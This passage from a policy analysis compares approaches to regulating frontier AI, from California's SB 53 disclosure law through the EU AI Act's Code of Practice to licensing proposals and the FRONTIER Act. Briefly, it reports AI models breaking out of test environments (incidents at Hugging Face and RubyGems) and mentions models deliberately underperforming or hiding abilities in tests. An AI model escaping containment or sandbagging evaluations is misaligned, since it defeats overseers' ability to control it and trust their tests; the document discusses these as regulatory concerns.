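These laws are a light form of management-based regulation, since each company plans its own risk management. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes the general argument for regulating AI this way. Its title contrasts a guardrail, which keeps drivers on a path set beforehand, with a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects other people only while someone holds the other end.

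Coglianese and Crum think it is unrealistic to rely mainly on prescriptive rules for AI, because systems differ in purpose, design and training data and keep changing. A precise rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written to prevent. If a law bans developers from using race as a variable, for instance, a model may still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race.

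Performance tests work better when a system has a single use. A regulator can test an AI-assisted car brake the same way as any other brake. A general-purpose model has so many uses that no comparable test covers them all, and a regulator may not be able to observe the harmful results.

Coglianese and Crum point out that regulators of food safety and chemical plants faced a similar problem. Facilities varied too much for uniform rules, so regulators required each firm to make and follow a plan. Some studies have found that this lowered risks, though Coglianese and Crum warn that success is never guaranteed.

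For AI, a firm would document what its system is for, list how it could fail or cause harm, take precautions, check whether they work and revise the plan. Regulators and outside auditors could inspect the records. Coglianese and Crum apply this to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car hit and killed a woman on a dark road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. An outside reviewer of the company's plan might have suggested more testing at night.

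Supporters of this view don't rule out all prescriptive rules. Where good practice is obvious, the law can require it. For example, it could require chatbots to give details of a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves.

The argument from variety is strongest for AI as a whole, which includes both film recommendations and cancer screening. It is somewhat weaker for frontier AI, because a handful of companies build rather similar models and a regulator has far fewer designs to understand. But these models can still be used in so many ways that it is hard to write a complete list of safeguards.

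Coglianese and Crum also ask for more than California does. They would let the regulator decide which management measures a company must take, such as adversarial testing, staff training or monitoring. The requirements should be tougher where the potential harm is greater or the system has already caused trouble, and could extend to a regulator approving the company's plan. In their account, the firm's own managers and engineers are mainly responsible for keeping the system under control. They also face pressure to launch before a rival, which is a reason to have someone else check how well they do it.

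### How much companies should have to disclose

Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step whose value depends on how California implements it. They say early choices about how much detail frameworks must include and how to handle incident reports will shape the state's approach for years.

If a company promised in its framework to "test for dangerous cyber capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards", nobody could show that it had broken the promise. Outsiders could check a framework that specified the tests, the score that triggers action and the safeguards that must be working before release, and they could compare it with a competitor's. But a detailed framework goes out of date sooner, and it may reveal to attackers where the defences are.

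Singer and colleagues recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential as models improve, so officials also need a way to decide which reports to deal with first. The statute requires little information that would help them decide. A report must contain the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Companies do not have to explain which safeguard failed or how they fixed it.

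The Carnegie study also urges the state to strengthen the pool of organisations that evaluate models and assess companies. Its contributors' later jobs suggest that this pool is small. One contributor has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, has joined OpenAI.

### Whether a weak framework is enough to comply

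Soon after SB 53 passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made the main objection to it, which is that the act sets no minimum standard for a framework. A company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing an updated framework. The act would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even one it found in a model already on the market.

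The example of a company that admits to doing almost nothing is probably too extreme. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that such an admission is not a framework. But a company could do almost as little without admitting it, by setting its capability threshold so high that no model is likely to cross it, describing its safeguards in general terms, and following the document faithfully.

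The penalties encourage companies to promise little, because a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's later paper, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The Illinois audit doesn't require this either, since the auditor measures a company against its own promises.

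Companies also face some pressure not to weaken their frameworks. A company that does so has to justify the change in public, where journalists, investors and its own staff can read the explanation. This matters more to companies that market themselves as careful.

Supporters' better reply is that a weak framework gives legislators useful evidence. If legislators can see that one company's threshold is far higher than everyone else's, they know where to set a minimum. On this argument, disclosure is the first stage of stricter regulation and should be judged by the regulation that follows.

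Much has followed SB 53. Illinois added audits within ten months. Moses describes two further Californian laws, one that sets up a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors and another that creates a register of AI auditors starting in 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo audits. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting.

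Legislators then introduced two major bills, AB 1 and SB 27, on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports both and says AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 could limit how fast AI capabilities advance. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports on a proposal to station independent auditors at the leading developers.

Stricter rules can follow disclosure quickly, but it is much less clear that disclosure caused them. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027 and will be anonymised. Officials may have learned from the confidential reports, and outsiders from the published frameworks. Mowshowitz instead credits events with making a bill like SB 27 thinkable, and Moses complains that companies' own risk reports understate threats and leave out important incidents. If that is right,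 the disclosures have so far been a poor source of the evidence they are meant to provide.

New York's experience also counts against the reply. Its legislature began with a duty to take reasonable precautions and ended with a duty to publish. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California's act was also weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Companies that can weaken a law before it passes can also resist the next one, whatever the evidence shows.

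The reply works best where legislators can revisit the subject every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that California can do this but doubts that Congress can, since updating a federal law may take years even when most people agree on the change. A draft federal bill described by the Institute for Law & AI would partly answer this concern, because it would have outside auditors judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, in addition to requiring the company to publish them.

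OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and bar the states from regulating the subject themselves, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Developers would have one set of rules instead of three. But state legislatures have done nearly all the tightening of requirements so far, and they would lose the power to do more just as the first official evidence from their laws comes in.

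## The view that the law should require a full risk management process

A company can comply with California's SB 53 by publishing a modest framework and following it. People who hold the third view think the law should also require developers to look for risks systematically, estimate them, compare them with a criterion fixed in advance, and hold a model back until its risks are acceptable. The European Union has gone furthest in this direction, through its AI Act and a code of practice that describes one way to comply.

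### Why disclosure may be too little

The steps of risk management depend on one another, so leaving one out can make the others useless. If a company tests a model carefully but has no criterion for judging the results, no one is obliged to act, even if the results are alarming.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' early frameworks with established practice in hazardous industries. The frameworks made little use of the existing literature on risk management, and they lacked both systematic ways to identify risks and a clear limit on total risk. Campos and colleagues worried most about the missing limit. Without a limit, risk can grow with each new model while the safeguards become less adequate.

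Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use more demanding methods. They work forward from a fault, such as a failed pump, to see what could follow, and backward from an accident to find what could cause it. They then estimate how likely each path is. Those who want the law to require a full risk management process see no good reason for a company to do much less if its product could help someone attack a power station.

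They also argue that competition would be less of a problem if the law required the same process from every developer, because a rival would then gain much less by skipping safeguards.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes with the most advanced capabilities, could seriously affect the EU's market, public health, safety or rights, and could spread widely. These providers must assess and reduce such risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

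Those duties are short and general. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turned them into detailed commitments on safety and security. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had appointed the group as independent experts, and they drafted the code over nine months with comments from companies and civil society.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. Even for a company that signs, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

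### Following the Code from the first risk to the release

**Identifying risks.** The developer starts with a list of possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It uses past incidents and near misses to decide which of them its model could create. Four risks are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
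- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. These might well include ransomware attacks on small firms, since the Code's cyber category includes making it much easier for criminals to get started. A developer's lawyers could argue that such attacks are not large or sophisticated enough to count. SB 53 would almost certainly not cover them, because the losses are far too small.

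Next, the developer models each risk by tracing how the AI could lead to harm. It gathers outside evidence, for example from incident databases and interviews with experts, and tests the AI. The testers have to match the skill and tools of the criminals in the scenario, which should make it harder to miss a dangerous ability. They also have to guard against the AI deliberately doing badly in a test. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most kinds of test.

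The methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is what developers of these models generally accept, so a company can't defend a poor test by showing that its rivals use the same one.

The developer then estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. It may express these estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". In the ransomware example, one company might calculate that its model adds $104 million a year in losses, while another might write "probability: likely, impact: moderate". Only the first estimate gives an inspector a figure to compare with actual losses later.

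**Setting a criterion and a safety margin.** The company must say beforehand how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must use measurable capability thresholds, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable.

The safety margin allows for the chance that the model improves after the test, that the testers missed something, or that users get around the safeguards. Suppose a company sets its threshold at solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its past tests have understated models' abilities by up to 10 percentage points. With a margin for this error, the company would act when a model solves 50%. The Code gives no figure and requires only that the margin be appropriate.

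If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risk again. This applies to development and internal use as well as release.

Independent external assessors must also test the model, and the company must give them enough access to do it properly. These assessors look for dangers in the model itself, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework.

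A company can do without assessors only if the model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call lasting 20 working days can count as a search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

**Justifying the release.** By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must normally give a detailed report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing these rules. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and what would make the justification fail. It includes the test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test, and any available reports from the external assessors. The developer must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

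The AI Office receives far more information than the public does. Companies publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also doesn't require the office to approve a launch, so a company can release the model without waiting for a reply.

The duties continue after release. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure that the model helped cause. It must later explain the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. Reports under California's law need only a short description of what happened.

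### What the company still decides

| Step | What the Code requires | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Four named risks and a search for others | Which other risks matter, and which scenarios to study |
| Modelling | State-of-the-art methods | The particular tests and experts |
| Estimating | Probability and severity of harm | Numbers or words |
| Setting a criterion | Measurable thresholds with a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable, and how wide the margin is |
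| External assessment | Qualified, independent assessors, with two exceptions | Which assessors to use |
| Reporting | A detailed justification | When to release the model |

The choice of how much risk to accept matters most. Two companies could do equally careful work on the same model, and one could release it while the other held it back because it accepts less risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees value in requiring companies to fix their criteria for acceptable risk in advance, because they then can't relax them just before a launch.

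This protection has a gap, because a company can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before release and can revise an existing one if it records how and why. A criterion set two weeks before release was probably written with the launch in mind. The company must send the AI Office the full framework and any later revisions, so officials can at least see when the company changes a threshold.

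### Proportionality and smaller firms

The Act calls for measures in proportion to the risk. Under the Code, a more dangerous model needs closer testing and more detailed records, and a company does not have to repeat an assessment that still holds. The Code also waives its rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little.

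The Code lets smaller firms give less detail in their reports, put one board member in charge of oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with external assessment. The Act also allows them simpler ways to comply. But the Code does not let a small firm accept more risk than a large one, which seems right because a victim's losses don't depend on the size of the developer.

How many companies need this relief depends on the threshold. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered every frontier model of the time. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission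 to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, rules meant for frontier companies could cover many that are well behind the frontier.

### Linking a danger sign to a safeguard

The Code does not specify how to use a test score to determine how strong a model's safeguards need to be. Campos and colleagues propose a method in which the company first sets a risk tolerance, their term for a risk acceptance criterion. They prefer to state it in numbers, as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. Where the damage is difficult to measure, the company can describe it in words and limit its probability. For example, it might accept at most a 10% chance per year that its model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

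No test measures that chance directly, so the company uses pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as the share of hacking tasks a model can solve. A key control indicator is a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as how often users trick the model into helping with a crime. Each pair forms a rule that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level.

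Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical rule. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the company must protect it from theft at level 3 on a security scale. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

Once a company has set its tolerance and the danger sign, it can calculate the minimum strength of its safeguards. In the ransomware example, suppose a company tolerates $26 million a year in added losses. A model that doubles the attackers' success rate adds about $104 million without safeguards, so the safeguards must prevent at least 75% of the added losses (1 − 26/104). A model that triples the success rate adds about $209 million, so the safeguards must prevent about 88%. If the best available safeguards prevent only 75%, the company must stop developing the stronger model until it finds better safeguards.

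The figures are hard to get. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to solve to raise a criminal group's chance of success by, say, 10 percentage points. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the framework, later led the ransomware study, which used a similar method and produced very uncertain results.

The company can do most of this work before the final training run. It can model the risks, set its risk tolerance and prepare safeguards while it is still planning the model, which leaves mainly measurement and open-ended testing for later. Starting early would shorten any delay to the release and let the company choose its limits before it faces pressure to meet a launch date.

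Campos and colleagues go further than the Code in arguing that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, and that companies should set it only until regulators do. Their model is aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Supporters of the third view can adopt the if-then rules without having regulators set the tolerance, but then each company chooses the tolerance on which all of its rules depend.

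### The Commission's new powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The powers cover general-purpose models, including those that may pose systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office can demand information, evaluate models and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

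Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, California's cut-off for large developers, that would be $15 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation is also "finable on its own", according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web.

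These powers could make a practical difference. Before August, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June.

The first serious test is the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies in July. The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and partly concern whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

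Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Both companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies at all to a model that escapes from a test.

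The Act's structure gives the companies some support. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. Such a law is hard to apply to a model that only the developer's own staff have used. The power to withdraw a model is also of little use when nobody outside the company can buy it.

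The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports this reading, since signatories agree to manage risks during development and to isolate models so they can't copy themselves out. But the Code is voluntary, so it can't extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts.

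The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better. If the duties began only at release, a company could run a dangerous model internally for months with no duty under the Act to assess it. Still, the exemption must have some effect, and a court might reasonably exempt research that stays inside the laboratory while applying the Act once a model reaches other people's systems.

Incident reporting raises a similar problem. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another escape in May, involving the software service RubyGems.

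Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could check whether signatories have kept their promises under the Code. He also pointed out that if penalties target one model at a time, a company can say it has shut that model down and is now using a different one. He would therefore like regulators to consider measures such as cutting off internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

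### Whether the methods are good enough

The most serious objection to the third view is that the law would require companies to do things nobody can yet do reliably. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on managing frontier risks and warn that some emerging safety practices may undermine established ones. Marta Ziosi was herself a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code.

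Campos and colleagues also acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk below the tolerance. So although their framework's if-then rules are clear, a company may have little basis for the numbers in them.

Legally requiring companies to use weak methods could do some harm. A company might submit a long report whose central estimate is little better than a guess, and officials might then treat the risk as settled. After an accident, the company could point to the report as proof that it had been careful. Preparing the report would also leave its safety staff less time to build defences.

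The objection applies to some steps much more than others. Companies can already list likely misuses, report incidents and let outsiders test a model. Estimating how much a model would add to losses is harder, as the ransomware study showed. The hardest step is showing that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a way to do this with high confidence for large language models.

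Supporters reply that companies will develop better methods if they need them to release their products. The Code tries to encourage this by requiring state-of-the-art methods, so the standard rises as research improves. Samwald and colleagues also say that a company that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should get recognition for it.

The safety margin gives companies a more direct reason to improve their tests. In the earlier example, a company whose tests could be wrong by 10 points had to act when a model solved 50% of the hacking tasks. If it reduced the possible error to 2 points, it could wait until a model solved 58%. Better tests would let it release some models sooner or with fewer restrictions, which could easily be worth the cost of developing the tests.

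The rising standard may also discourage some companies from publishing better tests, because a company that publishes a better but expensive test helps to define the state of the art and might then have to keep using it. The Code encourages developers to share methods, which would spread the cost, but a company could still prefer to keep its methods private. Little evidence exists yet on which effect is stronger, because the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026.

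The reply seems reasonable for testing and estimation, where more money and effort would probably help. It is weaker where the basic science is missing, because a legal duty can't guarantee a discovery. In that case, under the Code, the company should not proceed. But because the company chooses its own criterion for acceptable risk and can state its estimate in words, it may be able to call the risk acceptable anyway.

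The AI Office would then have to show that the company's justification was inadequate, and it would need staff who understand the models about as well as the company does. The chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, but warned that the Commission would struggle to recruit them without faster hiring and better pay.

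## The view that government should set the limit on risk and inspect companies

The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to set a limit in advance on how much risk it will accept, but lets the developer choose that limit. People who hold the fourth view think a private company should not make that choice. They want a public authority to set the limit, send its own inspectors to check, and stop any developer that exceeds it. Many would also require the developer to show that its system is safe before going ahead, rather than leave officials to show that it is dangerous.

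### The licensing proposals of 2023

This view is older than the AI laws described so far. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave three reasons why self-regulation would probably not be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. Misuse is hard to prevent reliably once many people use a model. Models can also spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards.

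"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed safety standards, a requirement that developers register and report, and a way to enforce both. One option was an authority that punishes companies for breaking the standards. A stronger option was a licence, which a developer would need before releasing a frontier model and perhaps before training one. The authority would then have to give its approval in advance, instead of reacting after something went wrong.

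Anderljung and colleagues did not insist on licensing, and they warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly. The group included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who did not write on their employers' behalf.

Later that year, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers went further in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, writing that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to pause it if worrying abilities appeared. In 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with a similar aim. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

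### Who may accept a risk for other people

In the ransomware example, a developer with working safeguards still added about $52 million a year to small firms' losses. If its managers call that acceptable, they are making a decision about other people's money. The firms did not agree to those losses and cannot vote the managers out. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, society decides what is tolerable, and an elected legislature has a better claim to speak for society than a company's board does.

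The company also gains from a generous limit. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company considered acceptable. Collman and colleagues suspect this is deliberate, because an honest estimate of the total risk could frighten investors and lead legislators to ask whether such companies should exist at all. Companies have this incentive even if it isn't why they omitted the figure.

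Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes the same position. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked that any federal law "empower the government, not AI companies," to set binding safety standards.

Companies often accept risks on other people's behalf. A carmaker, for example, knows that some of its cars will kill pedestrians, but it sells them under safety rules that a public authority wrote. Most places have no equivalent rules for frontier AI developers.

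A stronger objection is that officials have interests too. A government that wants a model for its armed forces may accept more danger than the public would. An official may also be too cautious, because people will blame her for a disaster but not for a useful product that never appeared. Giving government the decision therefore does not guarantee a sensible limit, though it does let voters remove the people who set it.

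The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the limit is $50 million a year in added losses, and the best tests estimate that a new model would add between $10 million and $200 million. The developer can release the model if officials must prove that it exceeds the limit, but not if the developer must prove that it is within the limit. Many models would be in this position if estimates were as uncertain as those in the ransomware study.

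### ARI's federal standards and examiners

ARI's August 2026 plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover any developer that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
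- offensive hacking
- the automation of AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns by foreign states
- autonomy, including loss of human control

For each area, the developer explains how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, what result triggers a response and when it will notify the authorities.

So far this resembles California's SB 53. The main difference is that a federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle. Developers would contribute their knowledge, but ARI insists that "input is different from authorship". If one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require all developers to adopt it in the next cycle. The regulator could change the technical requirements as methods improve, but could never reduce the margin of safety.

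Government examiners would then check two things: whether the developer follows its framework, and whether the framework meets the federal standards. The Illinois auditor checks only the first. ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers help with that part, in three phases:

1. The government does all the examining.
2. In each risk area, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer both examine the company.
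3. Two verifiers examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, while the government keeps a share of the work.

Only the government would judge whether a framework is adequate. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. Both payment rules should make it easier for a verifier to report unfavorable findings.

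Developers would also report every quarter on how far AI is automating their own research, including the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of results that a person checks. ARI is concerned that automated research could improve models faster than the regulator can update its standards.

In a short passage on the burden of proof, ARI says it wants a developer to halt while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. This would prevent the company from releasing a model before the dispute is settled. But ARI sets no deadline for settling disputes, so an examiner's weak objection could delay a model for as long as a strong one.

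ARI also does not say how much total risk the public should accept. The regulator it proposes would approve tests, thresholds and safeguards, and could tighten all of them without stating how many deaths or how much damage would be acceptable.

### Hazard levels and examiners inside companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, starts from how the United States handles nuclear materials and dangerous germs. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Each category or level has its own required protections.

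The proposal would create similar levels for AI models. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they already do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while the company builds a model. They would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

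Contractors that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would also have to assess the risks, have the system tested independently before use, and tell the government about known dangers. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk or recklessly ignored warning signs could be liable for the resulting harm.

The hazard scale comes closer to a public limit than ARI's plan does, since the government would decide how dangerous a model is and what protection it requires. But the comparison with biosafety is limited, because a laboratory usually knows which germ it has and can learn from decades of cases what that germ does. A developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do, and those capabilities can change when someone gives the model better tools.

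The proposal also leaves out what would happen if an examiner found the safeguards too weak. It describes penalties for defence contractors but none for a company that sells only to the public, and it does not say whether an examiner could delay a release.

### Safety cases

A developer that has to prove its system is safe needs an accepted way to do so. Other hazardous industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with one overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for the weakest claim.

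In the ransomware example, the overall claim might be that public access to a model will add no more than $26 million a year to small firms' losses. The developer could support it like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How a reviewer might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a whole attack by itself | Hacking tests with the tools that criminals use | The testers gave up too soon |
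| The safeguards block most help to criminals | Experts' attempts to get around them | Criminals will have more time than the experts did |
| Staff find and close criminal accounts quickly | Records from earlier models | The new model may attract different criminals |
| Nobody can steal the model and remove the safeguards | Security tests | The tests did not include a bribed employee |

A safety case is more demanding than a list of test results, because the developer has to explain why the results make the overall claim true. It also applies to a particular use, so a case for a model that answers questions in a chat window would need new evidence before the company let the same model run commands on a network.

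Some developers already use the term "safety case". Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a safety case before general release of a model with certain dangerous abilities, but the company's own governance body decided whether the case was adequate. Under the fourth view, a public authority would make that decision.

OpenAI went further on timing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. It believes structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new kinds of complexity emerge as models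 become more capable.

### Hazards nobody has listed

The table above covers only the paths to harm that somebody thought of, so a safety case can be sound on every path it lists and still miss an important one. Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield, where a person has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those they cannot yet detect. They found that developers' frameworks mostly addressed the first task and largely ignored the third.

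Anthropic's March 2025 policy shows how the gap can arise. The company promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that failing to understand a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

A model may also hide an ability during a test, so even a hazard on the list can go unnoticed.

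A developer can reduce the problem but not solve it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested avoiding large jumps in ability between one model and the next, so that experience with the old model would still help the developer understand the new one. Investigators can also study near misses, as the petroleum industry does to identify unrecorded dangers and give each one a plan and a responsible manager.

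Collman and colleagues want developers to go further and estimate the total risk, including a figure for what they have probably missed, even if that figure is partly a guess. Publishing it would at least let outsiders challenge it. But two honest experts could give figures that differ a thousandfold, and no test would show which was closer. The regulator would then have to choose how pessimistic to be, and a sufficiently pessimistic regulator would never approve anything. Collman and colleagues might welcome that result, since they think disaster is the most likely outcome of building superintelligence with current knowledge, but someone who thinks the danger is remote would call it a ban.

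### The FRONTIER Act

Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The House referred it to two committees the same day. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from the state disclosure laws. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, which also excludes ordinary ransomware attacks on small firms. Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.

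Its incident reporting is broader than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

Large developers would also have to register before they develop or operate a frontier model. Registration is much weaker than a licence. The company files its address, owners and contacts and pays a fee, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse registration on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

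The bill goes beyond disclosure in three main ways. First, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. That would address ARI's complaint that a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed private verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate for both internal use and release, and report to the company and the under secretary at least every six months.

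The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion a year in benefits and carry a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. Many people would reject that bargain, especially if they bore the risk and someone else received the benefits. The test also gives a company no reason to add a cheap safeguard once the benefits exceed the risk.

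If the verifier finds the safeguards inadequate, the company has 14 days to say what it will do. The bill fines a company that doesn't respond, but sets no fine for failing to fix the safeguards. Later regulations might add one.

Finally, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, but only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

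| | ARI's plan | November proposal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | A federal regulator | Several federal agencies | The under secretary |
| Who judges the safeguards | Government examiners | Government examiners inside the company | Licensed private verifiers, at the largest developers |
| Routine approval before release | No | Not specified | No |
| Emergency halt | 72 hours, longer if the government goes to court | Not specified | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
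| Stricter state laws | Allowed | Not specified | Mostly barred |

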